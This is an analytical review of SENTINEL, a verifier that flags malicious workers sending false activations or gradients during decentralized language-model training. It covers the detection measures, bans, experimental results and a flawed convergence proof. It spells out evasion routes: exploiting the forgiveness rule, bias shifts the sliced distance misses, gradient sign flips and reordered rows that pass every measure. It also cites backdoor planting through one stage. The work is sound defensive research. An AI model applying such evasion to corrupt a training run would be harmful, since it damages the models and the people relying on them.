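Because the reference is almost a single point, the sliced distance mostly measures how far the projected activations lie from their usual centre. Shifting the whole table moves some activations away from the centre and others towards it, and the two effects nearly cancel. A shift of length 2 more than triples the distance from an uncorrupted table but raises the distance from the averaged reference by only 0.2%. Copying columns widens the table along some directions and narrows it along others, and these effects also cancel out.

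Changes in spread are easier to detect with this reference than with an honest table. With 50 directions, the honest distance is 0.733, with a standard deviation of about 0.0008. Noise of 0.1 raises the distance by 0.004, or five standard deviations. With an honest table as the reference, the same noise raises it by half a standard deviation.

However, the minimum gap removes most of this sensitivity by keeping each fence at least 0.11 from the median, more than 100 times the standard deviation of the idealized honest distance. Adding noise of 0.5 or a shift of length 10 leaves the distance inside the fences, as does multiplying every activation by any number between 0.87 and 1.13. Real honest distances vary more than the idealized ones, so some allowance makes sense. Dolatabadi and colleagues set the detection parameters through preliminary experiments on each configuration.

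The baseline for real activations will differ from 0.73. Coordinates with means far from zero keep those means in the reference. The massive activations at the first token of each text also remain, because they are in the same rows of every table. Massive activations at full stops are in different rows each time, so averaging spreads them over many rows of the reference and makes them smaller.

The baseline also depends on the number of workers. In the 40-layer example, the organizer's single replica would supply the whole reference during the warm-up. The reference would have a standard deviation of 0.23, and honest tables would be about 0.62 from it. After seven more replicas joined, this distance would rise to 0.73 within about 20 steps even if every worker were honest, and the fences would have to adjust to the increase. The experiments don't test this, because all eight replicas run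 from the first step.

A verifier could avoid these effects by comparing the sliced distance with a recent honest table, which needs no more memory than the average. The verifier would still need the average for the three entry-by-entry measures, which work better with typical values than with values from one text.

### Containing a false table

If the third worker at stage 5 sends a false table, the workers after it in the same replica will also produce unusual activations, even though they compute correctly. Without further precautions, the verifiers would flag these workers too. Dolatabadi and colleagues call this the cascading effect.

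To prevent it, the verifier that flags the table notifies all later verifiers that the batch is tainted. They leave the batch out of their references and records, and they don't penalize the workers at their stages for its deviations. The false table still goes to stage 6, and the rest of the replica processes it as usual. This wastes the computation of 11 workers for one step, but the attacker gets no sign of being detected.

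Because the false table also spoils the gradients, the verifiers replace the activation gradients throughout the replica with their moving averages for each stage. If a worker instead sends a false gradient, the verifiers replace only the gradients for the stages before that worker.

The averaged gradient keeps training running but carries little information about the batch. If gradients for different texts were independent with mean zero, an average with β = 0.8 over eight workers would be about 12% as large as a typical single gradient. The weight updates then rely mainly on the other seven replicas. Dolatabadi and colleagues considered sending zeros instead but expected this to stall training in the affected replica. They leave the best choice of replacement to future work.

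The precautions work only if the error is caught where it enters. If a small error passes at stage 5 and grows large enough to be detected at stage 8, the verifier there flags an honest worker, and the procedure has no step for tracing the error back. Tainting also protects dishonest workers further down the replica, because later verifiers ignore all deviations in that batch, whatever their cause. An attacker willing to lose one worker could use this to protect others, but would gain little from the tainted batch because the verifiers discard its gradients.

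### Bans and forgiveness

Each flag adds one violation to a worker's count, and SENTINEL permanently bans the worker at the fifth. In the published algorithms, the checks on activations and gradients share this count. If a deviation is more than 100 times the permitted size, SENTINEL bans the worker immediately.

A sliced distance that is too small can't trigger an immediate ban. Distances are never negative, so a distance can't fall below the median by more than the median itself. The permitted deviation is at least 15% of the median, so the largest possible drop is 6.7 times the permitted deviation. SENTINEL therefore bans a worker that sends zeros only after it accumulates violations, unless another measure shows a far larger deviation.

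After 100 consecutive clean steps, the verifier subtracts one violation from the count, which protects honest workers from isolated false alarms. An honest worker that has a false alarm in one step out of 1,000 has a 90% chance of getting through the next 100 steps without another. A run of unusual batches is more dangerous, because five false alarms in quick succession trigger a ban.

Forgiveness also helps a patient attacker. A worker that repeatedly sends one false table and then behaves honestly for 100 steps never has more than one violation on its record. It could send about 40 false tables over the 4,000 steps after the warm-up without being banned. If the verifier flags each of them, the damage is limited to 40 lost batches, so the attack wastes other people's computation more than it harms the model.

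The verifier overrides these measures when more than half of a stage's remaining workers exceed their fences in the same step, because it treats such a widespread change as natural drift. It then clears the taints, keeps the gradients and adds the new tables to the reference.

The text accompanying SENTINEL's pseudocode says that no countermeasures apply during natural drift, but the pseudocode implements this only partly. It clears the list of tainted batches after the verifier has already added violations and banned workers, and it doesn't reverse either action. It also leaves flagged workers' distances out of the record, so the fences don't widen to include the new values. If the pseudocode is followed literally, a natural change that lasts five steps could ban every worker at the stage. A working implementation should therefore reverse the violations too.

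In the backward pass, the pseudocode counts workers towards the majority if their batches became tainted at later stages. Attackers in five of the eight replicas could therefore make a verifier at an earlier stage conclude that the gradients had drifted naturally, even if no stage had more than one attacker.

### Separate averages in SWARM

In the fixed grid, each worker always sends its output to the same worker in the next stage. Machines on the internet join and leave during training, so public runs need more flexible routing. SWARM, a method that Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023, keeps a pool of workers for each stage and uses separate machines called trainers to route the data. A trainer sends a small batch to an available worker at the first stage, receives the activations and forwards them to a worker at the second. It repeats this through the last stage, then passes the gradients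 back through the stages in reverse order.

Trainers already handle every activation and gradient, so Dolatabadi and colleagues use them as verifiers, which adds no traffic between machines. The researchers estimate that a trainer costs about $0.15 an hour on Amazon's cloud, compared with $1.21 for a worker used to train a 4-billion-parameter model. At those prices, 32 trainers would cost about 3% as much as 128 workers, so an organizer can afford to run all the trainers rather than trust volunteers with the role.

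In their SWARM experiment, 32 trainers each keep a reference for every stage. They synchronize these references once, at the end of the warm-up, and then update them separately. For trainer *i*, the reference for a stage is

*m*ₜ,ᵢ = β*m*ₜ₋₁,ᵢ + (1 − β)*h*ₜ,ᵢ

where *h*ₜ,ᵢ is the output of the one worker that processed the trainer's batch. Without the average over eight workers, the reference is rougher. In the idealized calculation, its standard deviation is 0.23 instead of 0.08, honest tables are 0.62 away and a table of zeros is 0.18 away. Zeros remain much too close to the reference, but the two values are less far apart.

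A trainer that sees one output per stage at a time also can't count how many of a stage's workers deviate together. The published pseudocode for trainers has no equivalent of the majority rule, so a sudden natural change would look like misconduct by one worker after another.

Trainers share violation counts and bans through a distributed hash table, a directory spread over many machines. A worker's violations against different trainers add up, and the trainer that sees the total pass the limit bans the worker for everyone. Trainers also check periodically whether they can forgive earlier violations. For tainted batches, they send back gradients of zero instead of the moving average, which Dolatabadi and colleagues found more stable. The stall the researchers feared in the fixed grid matters less here because the next batch takes a different route.

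However, flexible routing makes a missed attacker more dangerous. In the fixed grid, the attacker's false activations reach one replica, and in the worst case the verifiers flag the honest workers there. In SWARM, every trainer eventually sends data through the same attacker, which can distort all 32 references. The trainers might then flag every honest worker at a stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that SWARM needs especially well-calibrated thresholds and leave the problem to future work.

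Separate references could also lead trainers to judge the same worker differently. Dolatabadi and colleagues report that the references for activations became more alike during training. Those for gradients grew apart, but their standard deviation across trainers stayed around 10⁻⁷. That number is hard to interpret without the size of the gradients, which are also very small. The distances and fences for one worker at layer 12 developed similarly for all 32 trainers, which suggests more directly that they would judge that worker alike.

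The experiment also compresses the activations, because home internet connections are too slow to send them in full. The compression reduces each 1,024-number vector to about 41 numbers, and the trainers apply their four measures to these. This should help the sliced distance, since a random direction captures about five times as much of a shift of a given length in 41 dimensions as in 1,024. The compressed signal has one more coordinate for token information, which the trainers leave out because it varies too much between batches, so the four measures can't detect tampering with it.

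### Verification in public training runs

Dolatabadi and colleagues developed SENTINEL at Pluralis Research, a company that organizes public training runs on volunteers' hardware. In the company's first large run, in 2025, participants trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model. Snewin writes in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that the run had only weak verification, which checked the integrity of participants' code. Snewin expected stage-level checks to follow eventually.

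*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the system used for the next run. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines helped train a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Trainers carried all activations between the stages, so they could have served as SENTINEL verifiers. Volunteers could join only the middle stages, as SENTINEL's threat model requires. To keep out malicious participants, a central gatekeeper verified each machine's software package before admitting it.

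Pluralis has since removed the trainers. Its *What is Agora?* lists a September 2026 run that tested replacing them with direct routing between participants. *Training Architecture* explains the new design, in which each worker chooses a worker in the next stage and sends its activations directly to it. A central service still helps workers find each other but never handles activations. Pluralis' *Overview* lists defence against hostile participants as future work that is "not yet implemented".

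To use SENTINEL in this design, Pluralis would have to put trusted machines back between the stages or have workers send a copy of each output to a verifier. Sending copies would roughly double the volume of activations and gradients each worker uploads. A dishonest worker could also send a correct table to the verifier and a false one to the next worker, so the verifier would need a way to confirm that the two matched.

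## What SENTINEL caught and missed in experiments

In most of Dolatabadi and colleagues' experiments, SENTINEL kept training close to normal while a quarter or more of the workers at each attacked stage were malicious. These results provide little evidence about the sliced distance, because nearly every run used all four measures and the published scores don't show which one triggered each alarm. One experiment tested the measures separately, and in it the sliced distance alone failed to protect the model.

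### One kind of attack at a time

The main experiments use a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, Meta's open language model. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained it for 5,000 steps on C4, a large collection of web text, using 128 workers simulated on a few servers. Each run processes about 490 million tokens (96 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step), fewer than the model has parameters, so the experiments cover only the earliest part of training.

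Two of the eight workers at each attacked stage were malicious. The published percentages fit 24 attackers, which would mean 12 attacked stages. The attackers started after the 1,000 steps without attacks, in groups of about six, and all used the same method within a run. Depending on the run, they sent constants or random numbers, negated their output, flipped a random share of its signs, resent values from 100 steps earlier, or added a bias. In the "invisible noise" attack, they added noise meant to escape notice.

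The table shows some of the results. The last two columns give the loss on held-out text at the end of training. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so adding 0.1 to the loss raises perplexity by about 10.5%.

| Attack | Precision | Recall | Average steps until ban | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | – | 3.819 | 3.821 |
| Activations: all zeros | 100% | 100% | 6.5 | 3.809 | 11.761 |
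| Activations: negated | 100% | 100% | 6.4 | 3.824 | 4.109 |
| Activations: 1% of signs flipped | 100% | 100% | 6.3 | 3.825 | 4.670 |
| Activations: 100 steps old | 88.9% | 100% | 13.2 | 3.841 | 7.675 |
| Activations: bias added | 84.6% | 91.7% | 14.6 | 3.830 | 3.892 |
| Activations: invisible noise (99%) | 100% | 100% | 6.5 | 3.826 | 7.682 |
| Gradients: all ones | 88.9% | 100% | 1.0 | 3.816 | 10.630 |
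| Gradients: 100 steps old | 100% | 100% | 7.3 | 3.826 | 10.157 |
| Gradients: invisible noise (99%) | 100% | 79.2% | 211 | 3.943 | 4.176 |
| Gradients: negated | 0% | 0% | – | 3.893 | 3.893 |
| Gradients: 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 0% | – | 3.990 | 3.982 |

Without checking, some of these attacks destroy the model. When attackers sent zeros, the loss was 11.761, the same as guessing at random among Llama-3's 128,256 tokens. With checking, SENTINEL banned all 24 attackers and the final loss was normal. Banning workers who sent zeros took 6.5 steps, which is consistent with the earlier calculation that a sliced distance can't fall far enough to trigger an immediate ban, so these workers are banned only after five violations. A gradient of all ones deviates so much that SENTINEL bans its sender after one step.

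The step or two beyond five probably comes from tainting. When two attackers are in the same replica, the verifiers ignore the later one until they have banned the earlier one. With six attackers active at random positions, this should add about 1.5 steps on average, which matches the reported times well.

SENTINEL had a precision of 100% in the run without attackers, which presumably means that it banned no honest worker. If all the checks used the target false alarm rate, the whole run would produce about 410 false alarms, or about three per worker in 4,000 steps. The five-violation limit and the forgiveness rule could easily keep so few from leading to a ban.

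Results can vary considerably between runs. When attackers flipped 10% of the signs in their activations, SENTINEL flagged no honest workers on the web text collections C4 and OpenWebText. On a third collection, FineWeb, precision fell to 51.1%, which is consistent with SENTINEL flagging 23 honest workers along with the 24 attackers. The final loss was still close to normal, at 3.829.

Dolatabadi and colleagues repeated two of the activation attacks with five random seeds each. The loss had a standard deviation of 0.008 for old activations and 0.004 for invisible noise. The average F1 for old activations was 99.6%, higher than the 94.1% in the main results. Most other results come from a single run, so small differences in F1 between them mean little.

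### The sliced distance on its own

To test each measure separately, Dolatabadi and colleagues used a harder mixture of attacks. Three of the eight workers at each attacked stage were malicious, and all of them started at once. Each carried out a randomly assigned attack on either activations or gradients. With 13 attacked stages, a replica has about a 0.2% chance of containing no attacker, so nearly every batch was corrupted once the attacks began.

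The next table compares SENTINEL with versions that used only one measure. The worker counts are the whole numbers that match the published percentages.

| Measure | Attackers caught | Honest workers flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 34 of 36 | 51 | 40.0% | 94.4% | 56.2% | 6.332 |
| Sign flip ratio | 30 of 36 | 40 | 42.9% | 83.3% | 56.6% | 8.882 |
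| Z-scored distance | 27 of 36 | 9 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 10.274 |
| Mean absolute difference | 32 of 36 | 13 | 71.1% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 3.883 |
| All four | 36 of 39 | 7 | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% | 3.831 |

The sliced distance has the highest recall in the table and the lowest precision. Its recall is less impressive because it flagged 85 workers, and the 12 stages that would hold 36 attackers have only 96 workers in total. If all the flags fell within those stages, choosing 85 workers at random would catch about 32 attackers, two fewer than the sliced distance did. The mean absolute difference caught 32 attackers by flagging only 45 workers, where random choice would have caught about 17.

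The final loss was equally poor at 6.332, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 560, compared with 46 for a clean run. The model was badly damaged, though less than with the sign flip ratio or the z-scored distance alone.

The sliced distance alone flagged 51 honest workers, most likely because it missed some attacks or caught them late, and honest workers further along were flagged for errors that the other measures would have caught at the source. Oversensitive fences probably don't explain these flags. One measure outside its fences is enough for a flag, so adding three measures could only produce more flags on the same tables with the same fences. Yet the combined system flagged only 7 honest workers, so the runs themselves must have developed differently.

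Old activations are a plausible cause. They come from ordinary batches, so they differ in distribution from current ones only by 100 steps of drift. That drift may barely change a sliced distance, yet the attack raises the loss to 7.675 if nobody stops it, or to 10.157 when it uses old gradients. Missed sign flips in gradients can't be the main cause because they add less than 0.2 to the loss. Dolatabadi and colleagues don't break the results down by attack type, so this is a guess.

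The mean absolute difference, the simplest of the four measures, did almost as well alone as the full set, with a final loss only 0.052 higher. Adding the other three reduced the number of honest workers flagged from 13 to 7 and raised recall from 88.9% to 92.3%. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from the sliced distance.

The combination of measures had the best F1 and the lowest loss, which supports using several measures but doesn't establish that the sliced distance has to be one of them. A run with only the other three measures would help settle this, but Dolatabadi and colleagues don't report one.

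The 56.2% has other limits as evidence of how well the distance works. Each row seems to come from a single run, and the full system apparently faced 39 attackers while the others faced 36. The mixture combines attacks on activations and gradients, so there is no separate score for activations. A measure that works well on activations could fail this test by missing one destructive gradient attack.

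The sliced distance also loses most of its sensitivity to shifts because SENTINEL uses a moving average as the reference. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the sliced distance would work with a recent honest table as the reference.

The clearest evidence for the sliced distance is the layer-13 record described earlier, in which it immediately flagged two workers for flipping 1% of their signs. This attack changes very few entries but raises the loss to 4.670 if unchecked. The sliced distance can therefore detect it without help, at least at that layer, but the record doesn't show whether a measure that takes less compute would have flagged the workers at the same step.

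### How harmful the missed attacks were

Dolatabadi and colleagues plot F1 against final loss for more than 75 attack setups and argue that undetected attacks have a negligible effect. Their convergence theorem supports the weaker claim that the possible damage is proportional to the detection threshold.

Attacks that add a bias to activations fit the argument fairly well. In a test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL caught none of the attackers who did this, and the loss was 3.738 instead of 3.723.

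SENTINEL missed every worker that flipped gradient signs on C4, probably because gradients are spread almost evenly around zero, so flipping signs barely changes their distribution. The final loss rose from 3.819 in the clean run to between 3.944 and 3.990, depending on the share of signs flipped. The largest increase, 0.171, raises perplexity by about 19% and is more than 20 times the standard deviation between random seeds.

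The clean 1.2-billion-parameter model, trained for the same number of steps with slightly smaller batches, reached a loss of 3.723. Doubling the size of the model therefore lowered the loss by 0.096, little more than half of what the undetected sign flips added, so the increase from the flips was hardly negligible.

On OpenWebText, SENTINEL may have increased the loss when attackers flipped 1% of the gradient signs. The loss reached 3.990 with SENTINEL and 3.957 without it, compared with 3.773 with SENTINEL and no attack. The reported percentages are consistent with SENTINEL catching 4 of 24 attackers and wrongly flagging 29 honest workers.

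SENTINEL can catch most attackers and still let some damage through if it takes too long to ban them. On C4, it caught 19 of 24 workers adding the 99% version of invisible noise to gradients, but took an average of 211 steps to ban them. Checking removed about two thirds of the damage, with a final loss of 3.943 compared with 4.176 in the unprotected run.

SENTINEL was built to guard against training collapse, and none of these missed attacks caused it. But the loss is a limited test of harm. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev et al., 2026) shows that one malicious stage can plant harmful behaviour with little change in the validation loss.

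### Warm-up, memory and coordination

Another experiment varied the length of the honest warm-up. When checking started early, SENTINEL still caught most attackers but also flagged many honest workers, because activations were changing too fast for the fences. Precision stabilized after roughly 1,000 steps, so the main experiments use that length.

Another experiment varied how much the reference depends on earlier steps while attackers sent old activations. When the decay rate β is 0, the reference is the average of the activations from a single step.

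| Decay rate β | Precision | Recall | F1 | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.1% | 100% | 37.5% | 6.248 |
| 0.6 | 94.7% | 100% | 97.3% | 3.894 |
| 0.9 for activations, 0.8 for gradients | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.826 |
| 0.99 | 90.0% | 100% | 94.7% | 3.875 |

Without memory, SENTINEL was no better than a verifier that flags workers at random. A short memory was enough to fix this. At β = 0.6, the reference is about as smooth as an average over four steps, compared with about 199 steps at β = 0.99. Dolatabadi and colleagues' conclusion that the exact rate matters little holds for F1, but the loss at β = 0.6 was 0.068 higher than with the standard settings, so attackers or false alarms still did some damage.

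In both the failed run and the test that used only the sliced distance, recall was high, most of the flagged workers were honest, and the loss ended above 6. These results would be expected if errors spread through the pipeline before the verifiers could contain them.

SENTINEL remained effective against collusion when up to 60% of the malicious workers attacked together, but false alarms rose sharply beyond that. The experiment used invisible noise in activations, with three malicious workers among the eight at each stage. Collusion here mainly means attacking at the same time. The workers don't adjust their false values to one another's, and attacks that did so could be harder for the verifier to catch.

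Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack by workers who know how SENTINEL checks them. SENTINEL caught all of these workers and made no false accusations, whether they attacked activations or gradients. The final losses were 3.835 and 3.818, compared with about 7.78 without checking. This is a good result against a destructive attack, but the experiment doesn't show how SENTINEL would do against workers who use the same knowledge to keep their changes small and accept slower damage.

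### Larger models and longer runs

SENTINEL's results on mixed attacks, the most realistic test, are weaker than most of its results on single attacks. The paper describes F1 scores above 90%, but the figure in its conclusion is above 85%. In the main setup, SENTINEL scored 87.8% on C4, 86.7% on FineWeb and 89.5% on OpenWebText. Of the 17 mixed-attack results for the full system across all setups, two exceed 90% and seven are below 85%.

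SENTINEL also took longer to ban attackers, an average of 53 to 78 steps. Each replica has about five attackers, and those hidden behind others can be banned only after the others are. Attacks that are hard to detect add to the delay. Even so, the final losses were within 0.013 of those in clean runs, which is better than one would expect from the F1 scores.

Dolatabadi and colleagues then tried other models, including small versions of Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3. These two use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only some parts of a layer. The table shows some of the results for mixed attacks, including two runs of 30,000 steps.

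| Model and data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Loss under attack | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 0.6 billion, C4 | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| Llama-4, 0.4 billion, FineWeb-EDU | 73.5% | 92.3% | 81.8% | 3.617 | 3.628 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 1 billion, FineWeb-EDU | 94.6% | 97.2% | 95.9% | 3.421 | 3.393 |
| Llama-3, 4 billion, FineWeb | 94.9% | 68.6% | 79.6% | 3.714 | 3.668 |
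| Llama-3, 0.6 billion, C4, 30,000 steps | 76.0% | 86.4% | 80.9% | 3.357 | 3.347 |
| NanoGPT, 0.25 billion, C4, 30,000 steps | 91.2% | 86.1% | 88.6% | 3.747 | 3.650 |

The largest model in the paper has 4 billion parameters and ran on 176 simulated workers. SENTINEL missed nearly a third of the attackers, but the damage was small, with a loss 0.046 above that of the clean run. This test included only attacks on activations, not the gradient attacks that were hardest for SENTINEL to detect in the smaller model.

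In the longer runs, half of the workers at each attacked stage were malicious, more than SENTINEL's assumptions allow. But only one attacked at a time, so false tables were never in the majority. Half of the bans came within five steps, the minimum for attacks that don't trigger an immediate ban. The average time to a ban ranged from 44 to 320 steps because a few attackers lasted much longer.

The fences can fail badly on a new configuration, as they did with the 1.2-billion-parameter model, which had 64 workers and three attackers among the eight at each attacked stage. SENTINEL caught every worker that sent random numbers or added invisible noise, and it flagged no honest workers. When attackers sent old activations, recall was 100% but precision was only 37.5%. Three in eight is 37.5%, so a verifier that flagged every worker at the attacked stages would get the same scores.

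The run still reached a loss of 3.774, only 0.051 above the clean value, so the honest workers must have contributed a good deal before SENTINEL flagged them. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that SENTINEL needs to raise fewer false alarms in this case and say they did little tuning for the larger setups.

With the same model, SENTINEL caught none of the workers that added a bias to their activations or gradients. With biased gradients, the loss rose from 3.723 to 3.805. In another test, with the 0.6-billion-parameter model on 256 workers, SENTINEL caught only 25.6% of the workers that added a bias to their activations, and the final loss was 3.981. It caught every worker that added noise or sent random values, and the losses in those runs were 3.898 and 3.900.

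A bias is a shift, and as calculated earlier, a shift hardly changes the sliced distance from an averaged reference. SENTINEL's poor results for biases in activations are consistent with this. They also mean that the three entry-by-entry measures didn't make up for the sliced distance's low sensitivity to shifts.

### Training on separate machines

The SWARM experiment is closer to a public training run. Dolatabadi and colleagues rented 128 separate machines on Amazon's cloud to train the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and 32 trusted trainers carried data between them. Three of the eight workers at each attacked stage were malicious. They stopped the run after 2,500 steps to limit the cost.

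When the attackers manipulated only gradients, SENTINEL had a recall of 75.0% and an F1 of 85.7%. When they manipulated both gradients and activations, recall fell to 66.7% and F1 to 80.0%. Precision was 100% in both cases, so no honest workers were flagged, even though one missed attacker could have led trainers to flag every honest worker at a stage.

Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute the low recall to weak attacks that didn't disrupt training. Their loss curves show that training continued normally with SENTINEL and broke down without it. They report detection scores for these runs but no table of final losses, and an increase of 0.1 or 0.2 can be easy to miss on a plot scaled to show a breakdown. The missed attacks didn't make training break down, but they may have done as much damage as the undetected sign flips did in the main experiments.

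SWARM also compresses the activations, so the researchers tested compression separately on simulated workers. SENTINEL scored an F1 of 92.8% against mixed attacks. It caught every worker that sent old or random activations, but none that added a random bias. That run ended at 4.325, compared with about 4.25 when attackers sent constants and SENTINEL caught them all.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also combined SENTINEL with Krum and Bulyan, two established methods for averaging weight gradients when some may be false. These methods protect the exchange between replicas, which SENTINEL doesn't check. Against mixed attacks on FineWeb, F1 was 86.6% with Krum and 82.9% with Bulyan. They report no significant effect on training, but the losses of 3.873 and 3.883 are about 0.05 higher than with ordinary averaging. That increase may be acceptable in return for protection against false weight gradients,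 but these experiments didn't include any.

### Since publication

No one seems to have independently replicated SENTINEL between its publication in March 2026 and early December. Pluralis does not include SENTINEL among the four papers it lists as the research foundations of its training system, Agora.

Using SENTINEL in one of the company's public runs would test it under conditions that the main experiments leave out. In those experiments, the set of workers is fixed, and replicas keep the same weights because they average their gradients at every step. In the 40-day public run that Avraham and colleagues describe, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Some newcomers start with outdated weights, so even honest newcomers may produce activations that look unusual.

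Replicas in the current system don't have exactly the same weights either. According to Pluralis, each worker updates its own copy and averages only 5% of the parameters with its peers every five steps. Averaging all the parameters takes 20 rounds, or 100 steps, and the copies drift apart in the meantime.

Averaging can also fail. Snewin reports that in the company's 2025 run, some machines managed to average with only 10% of their peers. Honest workers' activations would then differ more than in SENTINEL's main experiments. The verifier would have to either widen its fences, which would let attackers corrupt activations more without being flagged, or accept more false alarms.

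## What a small distance does and does not guarantee

To support their experiments, Dolatabadi and colleagues claim to prove that workers who escape detection can disturb training only to a limited extent, which the verifier controls through its threshold. The proof fails because one step reverses an implication, and the reversed statement is false for the sliced distance. The proof therefore does not show that a small distance guarantees small corruption.

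### From a threshold to a limit on damage

The proof treats a table of activations as one long vector *h* of 12.6 million numbers and compares it with the reference *m*. A malicious worker sends *h* + δ instead of *h*, and ε is the greatest length that δ can have. The share of malicious workers at the stage is γ, and Ω(*h*, *m*) is the value of a measure such as the sliced distance. The argument has five steps:

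1. The false tables move the reference by at most γε, as explained earlier.
2. Assume that Ω has a Lipschitz constant *L*, which means that moving *h* by a length *a* and *m* by a length *b* changes Ω by at most *L*(*a* + *b*). An attack then changes the measure by at most *L*(1 + γ)ε.
3. The verifier flags a table if the measure departs from its usual value by more than τ. Setting *L*(1 + γ)ε ≤ τ gives ε ≤ τ/(*L*(1 + γ)), which Dolatabadi and colleagues treat as a limit on every undetected change.
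4. Such changes alter the stage's weight gradient, averaged over its replicas, by at most ζ = γ*G*ε. The factor *G* combines how strongly the stage's output responds to its weights with how strongly each later stage responds to its input.
5. If the weight gradients are wrong by at most ζ, then over *T* training steps

average of ‖∇*F*‖² ≤ (*F*₀ − *F*\*)/(α*T*) + (*C*₂ζ² + *D*σ²)/α

Here *F* is the loss, ∇*F* is its true gradient, *F*₀ is the loss at the start and *F*\* is a value the loss can't fall below. The variance σ² comes from the random choice of texts, and α, *C*₂ and *D* depend on the optimizer's settings and the smoothness of the loss. The first term on the right goes to zero as training continues, but the second doesn't. Since ζ is proportional to the threshold τ, halving τ cuts the attackers' part of the second term to a quarter.

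Dolatabadi and colleagues describe this as convergence to a neighbourhood of a stationary point, a point where the gradient is zero. The gradient can also be close to zero on a plateau where the loss is high, so even a complete proof wouldn't show that training produces a good model.

Steps 4 and 5 also have weaknesses. Step 4 assumes that errors are small enough for a linear approximation and leaves out the curvature of the loss. Suppose the later stages double an activation *h* and the loss is half the square of the result. The activation gradient is then 4*h*, so an error of δ changes it by 4δ, but the lemma's formula gives 2δ. The lemma also covers only the weights of the attacked stage, although false activations affect the gradients at every stage.

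Step 5 covers gradient descent with momentum, where each update mixes in earlier gradients. The proof needs α to be positive and another constant to be negative. The published formulas imply that both conditions can hold only if the momentum is below 1/√5, or about 0.45, and a common choice is 0.9. The experiments used AdamW, a different optimizer. Dolatabadi and colleagues say their bounds aren't the tightest possible. A more careful proof could probably fix these two steps, but Step 3 has a deeper problem.

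### Why small changes have small effects

The sliced distance does satisfy step 2. Let *A* be the correct table, *A*′ the corrupted one, *e*ᵢ the error in row *i*, and *R* the reference. The proof takes two lines:

|*SW*₁(*A*′, *R*) − *SW*₁(*A*, *R*)| ≤ *SW*₁(*A*′, *A*)

*SW*₁(*A*′, *A*) ≤ average over θ of (1/*n*) Σᵢ |θ·*e*ᵢ| ≤ (1/*n*) Σᵢ ‖*e*ᵢ‖

The first line is the triangle inequality. The second line pairs each corrupted row with its original. A better pairing would only make the distance smaller. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) states the same inequality for any pairing of two distributions.

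The last bound is generous, because a random direction captures little of an error. Noroozi (2026), in *A Lower Bound on the Sliced Wasserstein Comparison Constant for Translated Measures*, derives the exact share for a table whose rows all shift by the same vector. The formula simplifies to

*M* = Γ(*d*/2) / (√π Γ((*d* + 1)/2))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In three dimensions *M* is exactly ½. In 1,024 dimensions it is 0.0249, which agrees with the earlier approximation. The Lipschitz constant of the sliced distance is therefore *M*/√*n*, or about 0.000225 for 12,288 rows.

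For the idealized table and SENTINEL's averaged reference, the smallest gap between the fences and the median was 0.11. With three malicious workers among eight, γ is 0.375 and the formula from step 3 gives ε ≤ 356. Spread evenly over the table, this bound is 3.2 units per row, a tenth of a typical row's length.

Any change up to this size moves the sliced distance by at most 0.11, provided the verifier averages over enough directions, so it is sure to pass. Larger changes are not guaranteed to fail.

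### The missing converse

The proof shows that every change below the limit goes unnoticed, but the theorem requires the converse, that every unnoticed change is below the limit. Dolatabadi and colleagues first write that a worker can remain undetected "provided" its change is small enough, then restate the condition as "only if".

The converse is false because the sliced distance ignores row order. Shuffling the rows of the idealized table moves each row by about 45 units, for a total change of length about 5,000, or 14 times the supposed limit, but the sliced distance stays exactly the same. Lowering τ doesn't help, since the shuffled table would pass even with a threshold of zero.

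The formula can also give different limits for the same detector. If a measure changes by at most *L* per unit, it also changes by at most 10*L* per unit, so 10*L* is a valid Lipschitz constant too. Using 10*L* would make the supposed limit on undetected changes ten times smaller. Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude from the formula that a larger *L* leaves attackers less room. But *L* describes only the changes to which a measure responds most strongly, and the same measure may not respond to others.

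The last two steps need the limit on ε from step 3. Without it, the theorem no longer bounds the damage from undetected workers. SENTINEL may still work in practice, but the evidence for that is the measured losses. These were mostly close to normal, though undetected sign flips in gradients raised the loss noticeably.

### What would repair the theorem

The proof needs a lower limit on the measure's response as well as an upper one. Suppose that for every change δ an attacker might make,

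|Ω(*h* + δ, *m*) − Ω(*h*, *m*)| ≥ ℓ‖δ‖

for some positive number ℓ. If the table passes, its measured value is within τ of the usual one. The honest table's value may itself differ from the usual one by some amount κ, and the shifted reference can hide up to *L*γε more. So the largest undetected change satisfies ℓε ≤ τ + κ + *L*γε, or

ε ≤ (τ + κ)/(ℓ − γ*L*)

This works only if ℓ is greater than γ*L*. With three attackers among eight, the measure's weakest response to an attack must be more than 37.5% of its strongest.

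That condition is hard to meet even for simple attacks. If the reference were the correct table, a shift would easily meet the condition, because the sliced distance increases at the full rate *L* under every shift. With the averaged reference, a shift of length 2 raises the distance by about 0.0015, which is 3% of the maximum increase of 0.05 at rate *L*.

The other three measures fill some of the gaps:

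- **Mean absolute difference.** This has a Lipschitz constant of 1/√(*nd*), or 0.00028. Compared with the correct table for the same text, it would be zero only if nothing had changed. Against SENTINEL's averaged reference, however, honest tables for different texts all score about 0.80 in the idealized case, even though they differ greatly from one another.
- **Z-scored distance.** This equals 2(1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the entries of the two tables. Doubling a table leaves *r* unchanged, so a very large change can have no effect. For a nearly constant table, a tiny change can alter *r* a great deal, so the measure also needs a restriction before it has a Lipschitz constant.
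- **Sign flip ratio.** This has no Lipschitz constant at all. Changing an entry from 0.000000001 to −0.000000001 flips its sign as surely as a large change does, so the theorem's assumption fails for this measure from the start.

Using all four measures closes some of these gaps, but reordered rows can still pass all of them.

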